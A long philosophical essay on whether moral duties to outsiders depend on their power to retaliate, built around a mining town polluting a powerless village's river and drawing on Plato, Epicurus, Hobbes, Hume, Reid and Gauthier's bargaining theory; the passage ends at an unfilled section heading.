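# Does moral concern for outsiders depend on their capacity to retaliate?

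## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Philosophers have asked whether justice is fundamentally a bargain, a set of rules that people keep because they all do better with the rules than without them. The idea is at least as old as Plato, as Vanderschraaf notes in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011). If it is right, it is hard to explain why anyone should keep the rules towards a person who can neither hurt nor help them. Other philosophers hold that what people owe someone depends on what she is, or on what she could reasonably object to, and not at all on her power.

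Suppose a mining town lies upstream of a fishing village. The town can dump its waste into the river for free, or it can pay for a settling pond. If it dumps the waste, the fish will die and many villagers will go hungry. The villagers have no weapons, and they make nothing that the town wants to buy. No court has authority over both places, no third party will take the village's side, and none of this will ever change. The townspeople meet to vote on the pond. Does the village's inability to retaliate affect what the townspeople owe it?

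### Outsiders and leverage

The villagers are outsiders because they are not party to the arrangement whose members are deciding how to treat them. A person or a state can be an outsider in the same sense. Being an outsider is different from being weak. A neighbouring empire is also an outsider to the town, but nobody at the meeting would propose poisoning its water. The town's own infants are insiders, yet they can do no more to the miners than the villagers can. The villagers also lack leverage, which is the ability to make another party worse off, either by harming it or by withholding something it wants.

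Harming and withholding differ in the baseline for measuring the loss. Suppose the town would have a yearly income of 100 if the village did not exist. A village that could block the mine road and cut that income to 80 would have leverage through harm. A village whose fish were worth 20 more to the town than they cost would raise the town's income to 120, and would have leverage through withholding because it could bring that income back to 100 by refusing to sell. Either village controls a difference of 20. A town that cared only about its income and believed the threat would build a pond that cost 15 but not one that cost 25. The village in the original case cannot change the town's income, so such a town would not build it a pond at any price.

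These two forms of leverage match the two motives that the libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson gave for accepting morality, which are the fear that others will prey on us and the hope of gaining by cooperating with them. Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those self-interested agents would agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that the contractarian argument tends towards a minimal state that protects people from one another if the main motive is fear, but leaves room for more generous institutions if it is the gains from cooperation. The difference matters a good deal to people who can contribute a little but cannot threaten anyone, as is true of many people with severe disabilities.

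The capacity to retaliate is the ability to make others worse off in response to mistreatment, which is narrower than leverage. A villager who alone knows the safe path through a marsh has leverage because he can charge for guiding people, whether or not anyone has wronged him. He retaliates only when he refuses to guide people because they fouled his river. Some leverage disappears when the mistreatment happens. If the town forces him to draw a map, he has nothing left to withhold and cannot retaliate. Two sides are mutually vulnerable when each can seriously harm the other, which is not true of the town and the village.

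### Three claims that people run together

Someone who remarks that the weak get only what the strong choose to give them may have any of three claims in mind.

The descriptive claim is that people restrain themselves only towards those who can retaliate. Historians and experimenters can test this. A town that built the pond unasked, with nothing to fear or gain, would be a counterexample.

The rationality claim is that people have reason to restrain themselves only towards those who can retaliate. Its plausibility depends heavily on what counts as a reason. If a miner has a sister in the village, or cannot bear the thought of hungry children, his own wants give him a reason to vote for the pond. Defenders of the claim therefore tend to reason about people who take no interest in the other party's interests. David Gauthier, the most influential modern contractarian, called such people's preferences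 "non-tuistic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Donald Hubin with the objection that real people do care about others, and may not be willing to comply with terms worked out for people who do not.

The moral claim concerns obligation: people owe restraint only to those who can retaliate.

None of these claims entails another without a further premise. The philosopher Charles Mills argued in 1997 that white people have kept an actual agreement, sometimes explicit but more often implicit, to uphold white supremacy over people they excluded from it. Mills meant both to explain oppression and to condemn it, so he could say that an exclusionary contract had shaped much of history and still deny that it had any moral force. Conversely, the moral claim could be true and the descriptive one false if the town owed the village nothing but built the pond out of generosity. And anyone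 who thinks that a duty can go against self-interest can grant that the miners have no selfish reason to build the pond and still say that they must.

### Leverage as cause and leverage as ground

Suppose the villagers acquire a gunboat, and the town council, which had never discussed them, sends a delegation and votes for the pond. The gunboat caused the town's concern, but it does not follow that the gunboat is the ground of the town's duty, meaning the fact that makes the town owe the villagers the pond. The town may have owed it all along, and the gunboat may only have made the council pay attention. To find out which of the two someone believes, we can ask whether the town would still owe the pond if the villagers lost the gunboat. If they think the duty would end, they believe leverage was its ground. If they think the duty would remain and doubt only that the council would fulfill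 it, they believe leverage was a cause of the town's concern and perhaps a means of enforcing the duty.

Historical examples make this distinction easy to miss. Some groups won recognition only after they had learned to strike or riot. This history supports only the causal claim that their power to disrupt helped them win recognition. It does not show that their rights consisted in that power. Sympathy for the powerless does not prove that rights are independent of power either, because sympathy has its own causes, and feeling it does not settle what people owe.

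Self-interest can supply good reasons for treating a being well that have nothing to do with the being's own claims. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses Joel Feinberg's point that people who show infants no tenderness may help turn them into adults who will mistreat those same people in return. The risk of this delayed retaliation is a sensible reason to be gentle with a baby, but it is a reason for the sake of the people whom the grown child might hurt. It shows why one might treat the infant *as if* it mattered for its own sake, but doesn't show that it does.

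A contractarian can answer that why someone takes on a duty is a separate matter from whom he owes it to. A shopkeeper who signs a contract with a supplier purely for profit still owes the supplier payment. This is a good answer for parties who had some reason to sign, but it does nothing for the village, with which nobody had any reason to sign anything. It also makes protection depend on circumstances that may change. For that reason, *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the charge that such a theory cannot protect vulnerable people from the charge that it protects them only contingently.

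### Standing, justice and kindness

Owing something to a person is more specific than having a duty. Following Margaret Gilbert, de Kenessey (2019) calls such obligations directed and gives two examples. If someone is drowning and a bystander has a life preserver, the bystander has an obligation *to the swimmer* to throw it. If a man gleefully stamps another person's sand castle flat, he has wronged the builder as well as done something wrong.

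Someone has moral standing if they are owed something in their own right, so that mistreating them wrongs them. A miner might vote for the pond only because he promised his mother that he would. The villagers get clean water, but his obligation is to his mother. The villagers have standing only if leaving the pond unbuilt would wrong *them*. Utilitarians can use a less demanding notion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral status explains. For them, a being counts if its welfare must be included in the sum that determines the best action. They can also hold that ignoring its welfare wrongs it, but they don't have to.

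Having standing does not determine how much one is owed. Philosophers who believe in a highest grade of standing usually hold that it includes a very strong presumption against interference, such as killing someone or causing her to suffer. Some add a weaker reason to aid her and a reason to treat her fairly. Poisoning the river is interference, so the charge against the town is stronger than it would be if the villagers were hungry for an unrelated reason and the town had failed to send food.

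Justice also differs from kindness. A miner who votes for the pond out of pity is giving the villagers something, while one who votes for it as a matter of justice thinks they could have demanded it, and still thinks so when he feels no pity. In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described a third possibility between these. He imagined rational creatures too weak ever to make people feel the effects of their resentment, and concluded that "the laws of humanity" would require people to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain people's treatment of them. These duties of humanity rest on sympathy and do not depend on the other party's power.

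The strong version of the moral claim is therefore that people owe nothing to those without leverage, and the weaker version is that they owe them nothing *as a matter of justice*. Philosophers still argue over where the line between justice and humanity falls. Sugden argues in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that, on Hume's theory, a settled practice of helping people who cannot contribute would create obligations of humanity but not of justice. It is also unclear whether Hume's creatures have moral standing, because he thought that people are bound to treat them well but that they could have no rights, and it is not obvious that a duty with no matching right is owed *to* anyone.

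### Contractarianism and contractualism

Two traditions with similar names use the idea of an agreement, and they give the village opposite answers. Contractarians, who descend from Thomas Hobbes, look for the rules that self-interested agents would agree to. They understand justice as mutual advantage, a system of rules that leaves every participant better off than having none. The cooperative surplus is what the parties gain by keeping the rules, and a party's disagreement point is what it would get if they reached no agreement. The worry is that a party that would do well without an agreement can hold out for more. The political philosopher John Rawls described the outcome of an unconstrained bargain as "to each according to his threat advantage".

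Contractualists, following Rousseau and Kant, look instead for rules that people can justify to everyone affected, whatever each party's power. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would break principles that no one could reasonably reject as the basis of an informed and unforced agreement. A principle that let towns foul rivers to save the price of a pond would leave each villager hungry, while one that required the pond would cost each miner a modest sum. Scanlon compares such burdens person by person. Because the villager's burden is heavier, she can reasonably reject the first principle, even though the town could ignore her.

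Contractarians and contractualists both assume that people want to justify themselves to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, they differ over why people want this. Contractarians treat justification as a way to get others to do what serves one's interests, while contractualists consider it part of being a moral agent and think it needs no further benefit to motivate it. A miner with only the contractarian's motive has no reason to justify anything to the village.

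### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

Economists use two games that differ only in whether the weaker player has leverage. In the ultimatum game, a proposer divides a surplus of 10 units between himself and a recipient, who then accepts or rejects the division. If she accepts, each player gets the proposed share. If she rejects, both get nothing, so the disagreement point is zero for each. In the dictator game, the recipient has no move and gets whatever the dictator gives her.

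If the recipient rejects an offer of *x* units, she loses *x* and the proposer loses 10 − *x*. If she rejects an offer of 1, she loses 1 unit and he loses 9, whereas if she rejects an offer of 5, they lose 5 each. The lower the offer, the less she gives up by carrying out her threat to reject it. A purely self-interested recipient would still accept any positive offer, because one unit is better than none. A proposer who is certain that he faces such a recipient, and who can offer only whole units, will offer 1, or 0 if he expects her to accept when she has nothing to lose by rejecting.

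His calculation changes if he is unsure what the recipient will accept. Suppose he thinks half of all recipients would refuse anything below 4 and the other half would take any positive amount. An offer of 1 gives him 9 units half the time, an average of 4.5, while an offer of 4 gives him 6 for certain. He therefore offers 4 purely out of self-interest. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, the same man keeps all 10.

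Many real players give something away as dictator, and fear of rejection cannot explain why. Someone who offers 4 in the ultimatum game and gives 1 in the dictator game seems to offer three of the units because of the other player's leverage and the fourth for some other reason. He might feel sympathy, believe he owes the other player a share, or want to look decent in front of the experimenter, and comparing the two games is not enough to show which. Both games bear on the descriptive claim. Even if every dictator kept the full 10, that would not show that they owed the recipients nothing. The games are also milder than the river case in one respect, because a dictator only declines to share a windfall, while the town would be destroying something the villagers already have.

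### The positions

Like the village, the recipient in the dictator game has no leverage. The argument that nobody owes either of them anything has three premises. The first is that people have reason to accept a restraint only if they gain more from it than they lose. The second is that they gain nothing from restraint towards people without leverage. The third is that people owe one another exactly the restraints they have reason to accept. It follows from these premises that nobody owes restraint to people without leverage.

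Strict contractarians accept both the premises and the conclusion. Hume accepts the conclusion for justice but adds that duties of humanity remain. A more practical reply is that restraint towards weak outsiders usually does benefit those who show it, because few of these outsiders are as powerless as they look. Some philosophers keep the framework of mutual advantage but deny that it must exclude people who have nothing to offer. Vanderschraaf argues that its rules need not reserve the benefits for contributors, and Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that it can give even many animals enough standing to require decent treatment. Contractualists, Kantians and utilitarians reject the idea that what people owe depends on what it benefits them to accept. They base moral standing on rational agency or on the capacity for well-being and suffering, which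 the villagers have whether or not they own a gunboat.

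## Hobbes, Hume and their predecessors on justice between rough equals

### Glaucon's compact

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, a young Athenian named Glaucon presents a common opinion about the origin of justice as persuasively as he can, hoping that Socrates will refute it. On this view, doing wrong is good for the wrongdoer and suffering wrong is bad, but the harm of suffering it outweighs the benefit of doing it. People who have experienced both, and who lack the power to do wrong without suffering it, therefore agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it, and they call the terms of their agreement just. Justice is a compromise between the best situation, which is to do wrong with impunity, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong without being able to take revenge.

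Suppose that wronging a neighbour benefits the wrongdoer by 10 and harms the victim by 30. Someone who commits one wrong and suffers one ends up at −20 without the compact and at 0 with it, so he gains 20 by joining. A man who can wrong others and never suffer for it gets 10 without the compact and 0 with it, so he would lose 10 by joining. Glaucon concludes that a man with that power would never agree to the compact.

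A person who can only suffer wrong gets −30 without the compact and 0 with it. She would gain more from it than anyone, but she has nothing to offer in exchange. The fishing village is in her position. Whether someone is strong enough to refuse the compact depends on who the other party is, so the mining town is in the strong man's position towards the village even if it has to bargain with all its other neighbours as an equal.

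### Epicurus on those outside the compact

About two generations later, Epicurus, in the thirty-first of his *Principal Doctrines*, defined natural justice as a covenant that people make for their own benefit, neither to harm one another nor to be harmed. In the thirty-third, which *The Genealogy of Justice and Laws* (2022) quotes, he denied that justice was a thing in itself. In the thirty-second, he applied his definition to outsiders, holding that nothing is just or unjust in relation to animals that could not make such compacts, or to peoples that could not or would not make them. The Greek, like the Saint-Andre translation, concerns what is just *with regard to* these animals, and so bears on what others may do to them. The Hicks translation reads like a remark about how the animals live among themselves.

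Epicurus treats a people that would not make a compact the same as one that could not, though only the first has made a choice. He also doesn't mention strength here. The villagers can talk and keep promises, so they are able to make a compact, but it would also need the town's agreement, and the town has no reason to give it.

Scholars disagree about how far Epicurus based justice on compacts. Asmis (2024), in *The Social Contract in Epicureanism*, considers it well supported that he traced the beginning of justice to them, and equally well supported that he distinguished just laws from unjust ones and recognised a virtue of justice. How these ideas fit together remains controversial. *The Genealogy of Justice and Laws* treats friendship as an essential cause of Epicurean justice. On that reading, people needed laws and penalties only after friendly relations had weakened and they had forgotten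 how useful justice was. The Epicurean compact would then be less of a truce than Glaucon's, though this would not help a people with whom the community had never been friendly.

### Hobbes on equality

Glaucon left open whether anyone is strong enough to refuse the compact. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that no human being is. "The weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", he wrote, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He thought that people differ in strength and cleverness, but not by enough to make anyone safe.

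Hobbes derived conflict from this equality. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Anyone who plants a field must expect others to unite and take it, along with his liberty or his life. His best protection is to overpower them before they overpower him. Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake, which forces their more modest neighbours to expand as well. The result is a state of war, by which Hobbes meant a known readiness to fight, not continuous battle. Nobody then has reason to farm, build or trade, because nobody can count on keeping the results.

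In this condition everyone has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies. A right, for Hobbes, is only a liberty. Someone with a right to a harvest is free to take it, but nobody else is obliged to leave it to him. Hobbes argues that rational people should seek peace where they can hope to get it, and should give up this right to everything if others will do the same. Each should keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. Someone who gave up the right alone would make himself prey. Justice, in Hobbes's strict sense, is keeping covenants, and it begins only when a common power can punish those who break them.

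Hobbes then considers a "Foole" who asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it benefits him and nobody can hurt him for it. Hobbes replies that no one can survive the state of war without allies. A man who openly says it is reasonable to deceive those who help him can get allies only through their mistake, and he cannot reasonably rely on such mistakes to survive. This reply depends on the cheat needing help, so it gives the miners no reason to deal honestly with the villagers, whose help they never need.

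Hobbes also argued that people should be treated as equals even if nature has made them unequal. Those who think themselves equal, he wrote, will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace must grant those terms. This argument protects people who are too proud to accept less, but only if their refusal to make peace leaves the other side worse off.

In Hobbes's terms, the town would damage the villagers without injuring them. He gives the example of a servant whose master tells him to give money to a stranger. If the servant keeps the money, he damages the stranger but injures only his master, because he had no covenant with the stranger. Hobbes thinks reason forbids cruelty, which he defines as taking revenge with no good in view. That prohibition doesn't protect the villagers, since the town has nothing to avenge and is dumping its waste to save money.

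### Irresistible power

Hobbes also considered God, whom nobody can hurt. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he argues that God has the right to rule people and make them suffer because his power is irresistible, not because he created them or because they sinned. Hobbes finds the same view in the Book of Job. Job's friends infer from his suffering that he must have done something wrong, but God accepts that Job is innocent and appeals only to his own power.

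Hobbes argues that by nature everyone had a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People gave up this right because none of them could enforce it, and they were safer setting up a sovereign. A man of irresistible power would have had no such reason to give it up, and could have ruled the others at his own discretion. Power therefore does not create the right to rule, since everyone starts with it, but being vulnerable gives people a reason to surrender it.

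Hobbes ascribes such power only to God. In Chapter 13 he argues, in effect, that no human being will ever have it, but his argument relies on facts about human bodies and alliances that do not hold in the river case. Where one side has nothing to fear from the other, Hobbes's argument leaves the stronger side with its original liberty and no reason to accept a duty.

### Why states are less exposed

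Hobbes thought that relations between kings came close to the state of war. Kings keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' territory, "in the state and posture of Gladiators". Yet he did not conclude that kings, like individuals, must submit to a common power. By arming against one another, kings protect their subjects' industry, so their subjects avoid the misery of individuals without a government. A state can post some of its people at the frontier while the rest farm, but a man who guards his own crops all night cannot work the next day.

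States therefore have less reason than individuals to give up their liberty. Hobbes held that the same laws of nature apply to them, but only in the sovereign's conscience, because no human court can judge between them. He also held that a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. He does not raise the difficulty that a small state may have no way to destroy a large one, whereas a weak man can kill a strong one in his sleep. The Athenians in Thucydides's Melian dialogue exploit this inequality. The argument from equality is thus weakest between states, which also have no sovereign above them to make up for the inequality.

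### Hume's powerless creatures

Hume's powerless creatures belong to a series of thought experiments in the second *Enquiry*. In each, he changes one feature of ordinary life and asks whether justice would still have a use. Nobody would need property if nature supplied every good as freely as air, or if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will keep them alive. A nation at war with enemies who observe no rules of war must stop observing them too, which recalls what Epicurus said about peoples that would not make compacts. Hume concludes that the obligation to be just comes from the usefulness of justice and lapses when justice has no use.

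In the case of the creatures, Hume changes the condition of equality. They can neither fight back nor withhold anything humans want, so they have no leverage. Without rights, they own nothing and keep their possessions only with human permission. Hume also denies that humans would live in society with them, since society requires some degree of equality. Humans would still have a duty of "gentle usage", but only compassion and kindness would hold them to it.

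Bargaining theorists such as Gauthier tend to keep this requirement of rough equality because, as Stark (2009) explains in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, people who are far stronger than their neighbours can already protect themselves by dominating or excluding them. Rules of justice would take this option away and give the stronger people nothing in return.

But Hume's argument depends on whose advantage counts. When goods are abundant, property is useless to everyone, whereas property for the creatures is useless only to the humans, since a creature that could count on keeping its hut would feel more secure and might build a better one. Hume's premise is that *public* utility is the sole origin of justice, so he has to exclude the creatures from the public, and he does so because they are weak. A critic can fairly complain that he has assumed much of what he wanted to prove.

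Hume's defender can reply that a rule comes into existence when those who would have to keep it see some advantage in doing so, not just because it would be useful to somebody. This is a plausible account of how people first come to have rules of justice, but a less plausible account of what people who already keep such rules among themselves owe to the weaker creatures Hume imagines when they meet them.

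### Native Americans and women

Hume thought that humans stand in the same relation to animals as they would to the creatures he imagined, which are rational but too weak to resist. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over the "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine that they stood in this relation to Native Americans too, and made them throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The words "tempted" and "imagine" imply that the Europeans were wrong and did owe Native Americans justice.

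Sugden points out that Hume says too little to show how he would have supported this. The most obvious support in his theory is that Native Americans could in fact resist, so the gap in power was smaller than the Europeans imagined. But then the injustice depends on a military misjudgement. If the Europeans had been as superior as they thought, they would have been inhumane but not unjust.

Hume's remarks about women raise a similar difficulty. In many nations, he wrote, men have reduced women to a kind of slavery and denied them all property. Men acting together are strong enough to maintain this "severe tyranny" in every country, but women are commonly able to break up the men's alliance by their "insinuation, address, and charms" and so share in the rights of society. Unlike Hobbes's weak man, who becomes dangerous by forming an alliance, these women gain their rights by dividing the men.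 Hume may mean only to describe how women obtained rights. If he also means to explain why they are entitled to them, a woman whom no man wished to please would seem to have no entitlement. But his word "tyranny" suggests that he thought excluding her was wrong.

Hume expected justice to reach more people over time. Rules that begin within a family spread to a society of several families, and then to several societies once these deal with one another "for mutual convenience and advantage". He thought history confirmed this. The process brings in outsiders as they become useful to those inside, so a town would extend justice to a village with fish to sell but not to one that makes nothing the town wants.

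### How much the duties of humanity leave out

Sugden argues that Hume regarded duties of humanity as binding. If they were optional kindnesses, the creatures would be in a dismal position. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume explained all moral obligation by people's feelings of approval and blame. People blame a father who neglects his children because the neglect shows that he lacks ordinary human feelings. On Sugden's reading, Hume considered a father's duty to care for his children as strict as the duty to repay a debt, even though young children have no more power than the creatures.

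Hume also wrote that a rich man has a moral obligation to share what he can spare with people in need. In eighteenth-century Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants from local property taxes. Sugden suggests that Hume may have seen this as putting a duty of humanity into law. If so, duties of humanity can be as binding as duties of justice, and the state can enforce them. The two differ only in what causes the feelings behind them. Sympathy makes people approve directly of relieving someone's misery, but they approve of repaying a lender who does not need the money only because they see the value of the general rule that people should repay their debts.

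On this reading, the town may not let the villagers starve. But suppose it poisons the river and delivers enough food every week to replace the fish. It may then have done everything that humanity requires. If the villagers had a right to the river, the town would also have needed their consent. A duty of humanity governs how well the town treats the villagers but gives them no say, so they could not refuse the deliveries and insist on keeping their river.

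They would also have no remedy if the town stopped sympathizing with them. In Hume's American example, the Europeans abandoned humanity along with justice, so the example does not show that duties of humanity are weaker. But when sympathy fails, people without leverage cannot compel others to respect what they are owed, as people with leverage sometimes can.

Sugden takes his evidence from the *Treatise*, but the creatures appear only in the later *Enquiry*. Hume asked readers to treat the *Enquiry* as the definitive statement of his principles, while Sugden relies on the *Treatise* because he considers it deeper. Even so, Hume says in the *Enquiry* that people would be "bound" to treat the creatures gently, which suggests that he did not consider gentle treatment optional.

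### Reid's objection

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) that Hume's system has no room for moral worth. Hume held that every virtue is a quality of mind that is agreeable or useful to its possessor or to others. Reid replied that something merely useful gets all its value from the end it serves. He argued that Hume's account therefore leaves out what Cicero called *honestum*, which deserves praise for its own sake even if it brings no profit. Reid thought Hume no better than Epicurus in this respect, although he credited Hume with recognising that people have unselfish affections. Reid's counterexample is a judge, who acts most virtuously when he sets aside every motive except a concern for justice and a good conscience.

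The objection is strong when applied to the creatures. Reid quotes a passage in which Hume imagines that he has borrowed money and asks what reason he has to pay it back. Suppose the lender is one of the creatures and would never miss the money. On Hume's account, the borrower has no duty of justice to repay, and compassion gives him little reason to do so either. Reid's standard seems to give the right answer, which is that he should repay because he owes the money, regardless of the lender's weakness.

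Hume argued that regard for justice cannot be the basic motive for acting justly. Respect for an action's virtue cannot be what makes it virtuous, because the action must already be virtuous for anyone to respect it. Reid answered that the goodness of an action is different from the goodness of the person who does it. Mice that free a prisoner by gnawing through his ropes do what a brave rescuer would do, but they deserve no moral credit. A man who frees the prisoner in order to torment him further deserves blame. Repaying a debt can likewise be right in itself, and the borrower acts well if he repays it *because* it is right. This distinction removes the circularity Hume objected to, but it doesn't explain why repaying is right. Reid believed that people perceive rightness through a moral faculty, much as they see colours.

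A Humean can say that this is what needs explaining, and that usefulness explains it. Usefulness explains why nobody owns the air and why the rules of property give way after a shipwreck. A Humean can also accept Reid's point about the judge, because Hume agreed that a regard for justice is reason enough for someone with a civilised upbringing. He denied only that it could have been people's original motive for being just.

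The best Humean answer about the powerless lender builds on that concession. Hume observed that general rules extend beyond the cases from which they arose, and Sugden uses this to explain how people might come to include those who cannot contribute. A borrower who has learned to repay his equals will probably be ashamed to cheat one of the creatures, and bystanders will blame him if he does. If moral obligation consists in such feelings, he has an obligation to repay. This gives the creatures more than Hume did, but it depends on what people are used to. In a community that had always cheated the creatures and saw nothing wrong with it, the borrower would feel no shame and nobody would blame him. Reid could still say that the borrower owed the money, but a Humean could say only that people elsewhere, with wider sympathies, would condemn him.

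## Gauthier's bargaining theory and whom it leaves out

If Hume's borrower repays a powerless lender, he does so because he would be ashamed to cheat. David Gauthier wanted a reason that would also move a borrower who felt no shame. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that people who care only about their own aims would still accept moral limits on how they pursue them. Moore, in *Gauthier contractarian morality*, quotes Gauthier's claim that morality follows from "the non-moral premises of rational choice", which would mean that it binds even people who don't care about others.

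Gauthier had another motive for leaving affection out. People who care about others may put up with arrangements that seriously disadvantage them, and he regarded this as a form of exploitation. A daughter who would nurse her father on any terms may end up with very bad ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some feminist philosophers have defended contractarianism on these grounds.

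### Constrained maximisation

Two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart would each save more of their crop if they helped each other harvest. But the farmer whose crop ripens first does best by accepting help and not returning it. His neighbour foresees this and refuses to help, so both lose part of their crop. Neither has misjudged his own interests, but both are worse off than if they had been able to trust each other.

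Gauthier's solution is a change of disposition. A straightforward maximiser takes whichever action serves him best, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with people she expects to cooperate, even when cheating them would benefit her more. She keeps to a joint plan only if it gives her roughly what a fair bargain would, and more than she would get if everyone acted separately. She must also expect to gain by following it with the people she faces, so she doesn't cooperate with known cheats.

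Someone who helps with the harvest only to protect her reputation "exhibits no real constraint", in Gauthier's words. A constrained maximiser who had received help would return it even if she were emigrating the next day and nobody would ever hear about it.

### When the disposition pays

Someone with this disposition gives up what she could gain by cheating, so a selfish person needs a reason to acquire it. Gauthier's reason is that people are translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what kind of person they are dealing with, and they will cooperate only with someone they trust.

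To work out when this pays, suppose that people meet in pairs and that a share *r* of them are constrained maximisers, or cooperators for short. The rest are cheats. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and his victim gets 0. Two people who cooperate get *u″* each, and two who don't cooperate get *u′* each, where *u″* is larger than *u′* and both lie between 0 and 1. When two cooperators meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and cooperate. Otherwise neither does. When a cooperator meets a cheat, she mistakes him for a cooperator with probability *q*, and he exploits her. Otherwise she refuses to cooperate and both get *u′*. Their average payoffs are then:

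Cooperator: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*

Cheat: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

Setting the first above the second and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition. Cooperators do better than cheats if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)]

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by deceiving someone with what two cooperators gain from each other. The second term reflects the cooperators' losses to cheats, which grow as cheats become more common.

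If *u′* is 1/3, *u″* is 2/3 and half the population are cooperators, the ratio must exceed 3. Cooperators who recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and fall for cheats 20 per cent of the time have a ratio of 4. Their average payoff is about 0.43, compared with 0.40 for the cheats. If only a tenth of the population were cooperators, the ratio would have to exceed 11. The required ratio also rises steeply when there is less to gain from cooperating. With half the population cooperating but *u″* at only 0.4, it must exceed 15, so cooperators who recognised each other 90 per cent of the time would do better than the cheats only if they fell for fewer than 6 per cent of the cheats they met.

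The calculation treats *r* as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but argued that it applies only to one person entering a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition strategically, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and the formula does not determine what they will all do.

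Even where the condition holds, this means only that the disposition is worth having. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier infers from this that acting on the disposition is rational too. That inference is open to doubt. A rich man may be safer if he becomes the kind of person who never pays a ransom, but it doesn't follow that he should refuse to pay once kidnappers have his son.

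### Why the argument does not reach people without leverage

In Gauthier's model, a cheat does badly only because people who see through him refuse to deal with him. He then gets *u′*, the payoff without cooperation, instead of *u″*, the payoff from cooperation. The villagers can see through the mining town, but this makes no difference because they have no cooperation to withhold.

The formula gives the same answer. As the gain from cooperating with someone shrinks towards zero, *u″* approaches *u′* and the required ratio grows without limit. When there is nothing to gain, no skill at judging character can make cooperation worthwhile. Restraint towards the village is even worse, because the town loses the price of the pond and gains nothing.

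The town could also dump its waste without becoming a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser joins a plan only if she expects to gain from it, so the town could keep every agreement with its trading partners, even at some loss to itself, and still ignore the village. Poisoning the river would be consistent with the disposition that Gauthier recommends.

### Dividing the surplus

People who expect to gain from cooperating still have to agree on terms. Gauthier's rule for this is minimax relative concession. A party's relative concession is the share of its greatest possible gain that it gives up. The rule selects the terms that make the largest such concession as small as possible.

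Suppose the town and a nearby port could build a road together. On terms the port would accept, the town could gain at most 60, which would leave the port with no gain. On terms the town would accept, the port could gain at most 30, which would leave the town with no gain. Between these extremes, the port gains 1 unit for every 2 the town gives up. If each gained 20, the town would give up two thirds of its maximum gain and the port only one third. Gauthier's rule gives 30 to the town and 15 to the port, so each gives up half.

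Gauthier later stopped treating the problem as a bargain between maximisers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2013 he described rational people as cooperators who do not want to leave any joint benefit unclaimed and who make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. The share a party keeps and the share it gives up add to 1, so the new rule selects the same terms in this example.

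Neither rule gives the village anything. No one will accept terms that leave them worse off than no agreement would, and any terms that included a pond would leave the town worse off. The most the village could gain from a bargain is therefore zero, so it has nothing to concede.

### The proviso

The outcome of a bargain also depends on the disagreement point. Suppose raiders steal 30 sacks of grain a year from some farmers and use up the equivalent of 10 sacks in fighting. They offer to stop in return for 25 sacks a year. The raiders would then gain 25 sacks instead of 20, and the farmers would lose 25 instead of 30. If the raids set the disagreement point, this tribute counts as a mutually advantageous agreement.

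Gauthier blocks this result with what he called the proviso, a condition he adapted from John Locke. It forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. One party worsens another's situation if it leaves the other with less than they would have had in its absence. Without the raiders, the farmers would have kept all their grain, so the raiders cannot use their raids to get better terms. Failing to help someone does not count as worsening their situation, since a traveller who leaves a stranger in a ditch leaves him no worse off than if nobody had come by. The proviso does let people worsen someone else's situation if they would otherwise worsen their own.

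Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, traces how Gauthier derives a set of rights from this condition. People come to the bargain with rights to their own bodies and abilities, to compensation if others use the fruits of their labour, and eventually to property in land and goods. They do not bargain over these rights, because the rights determine where the bargaining starts.

But the proviso protects only potential partners. In a passage that Lehning quotes, Gauthier says that people must have acquired what they bring without taking advantage of anyone else, then corrects this to "any other co-operator". The correction fits his reason for the proviso, which is that people will not willingly keep an agreement that makes permanent the losses the other side has forced on them. Raiders strong enough to strip the farms without loss to themselves would not need the farmers to agree to anything.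 The proviso would then not protect the farmers, though they would need protection more than before.

Even if the proviso bound the mining town, it might not protect the river. If nobody had ever lived downstream, the town would have dumped its waste for free. Paying for a pond would leave it worse off than it would have been without the villagers, so it could appeal to the exception. The exception would not cover forcing the villagers to work in the mine, because the town would then profit from their presence. Lehning also reads the proviso as requiring full compensation for the effects of one's actions on others. This would favour the villagers, but it seems hard to reconcile with the exception.

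In a second argument for the proviso, Gauthier asks what principles someone would choose if she did not know which member of society she was. He has her choose on the supposition that mutual benefit is possible. This excludes the villagers before she chooses, so she has no reason to protect them in case she turns out to be one of them.

### Technologically unequal peoples

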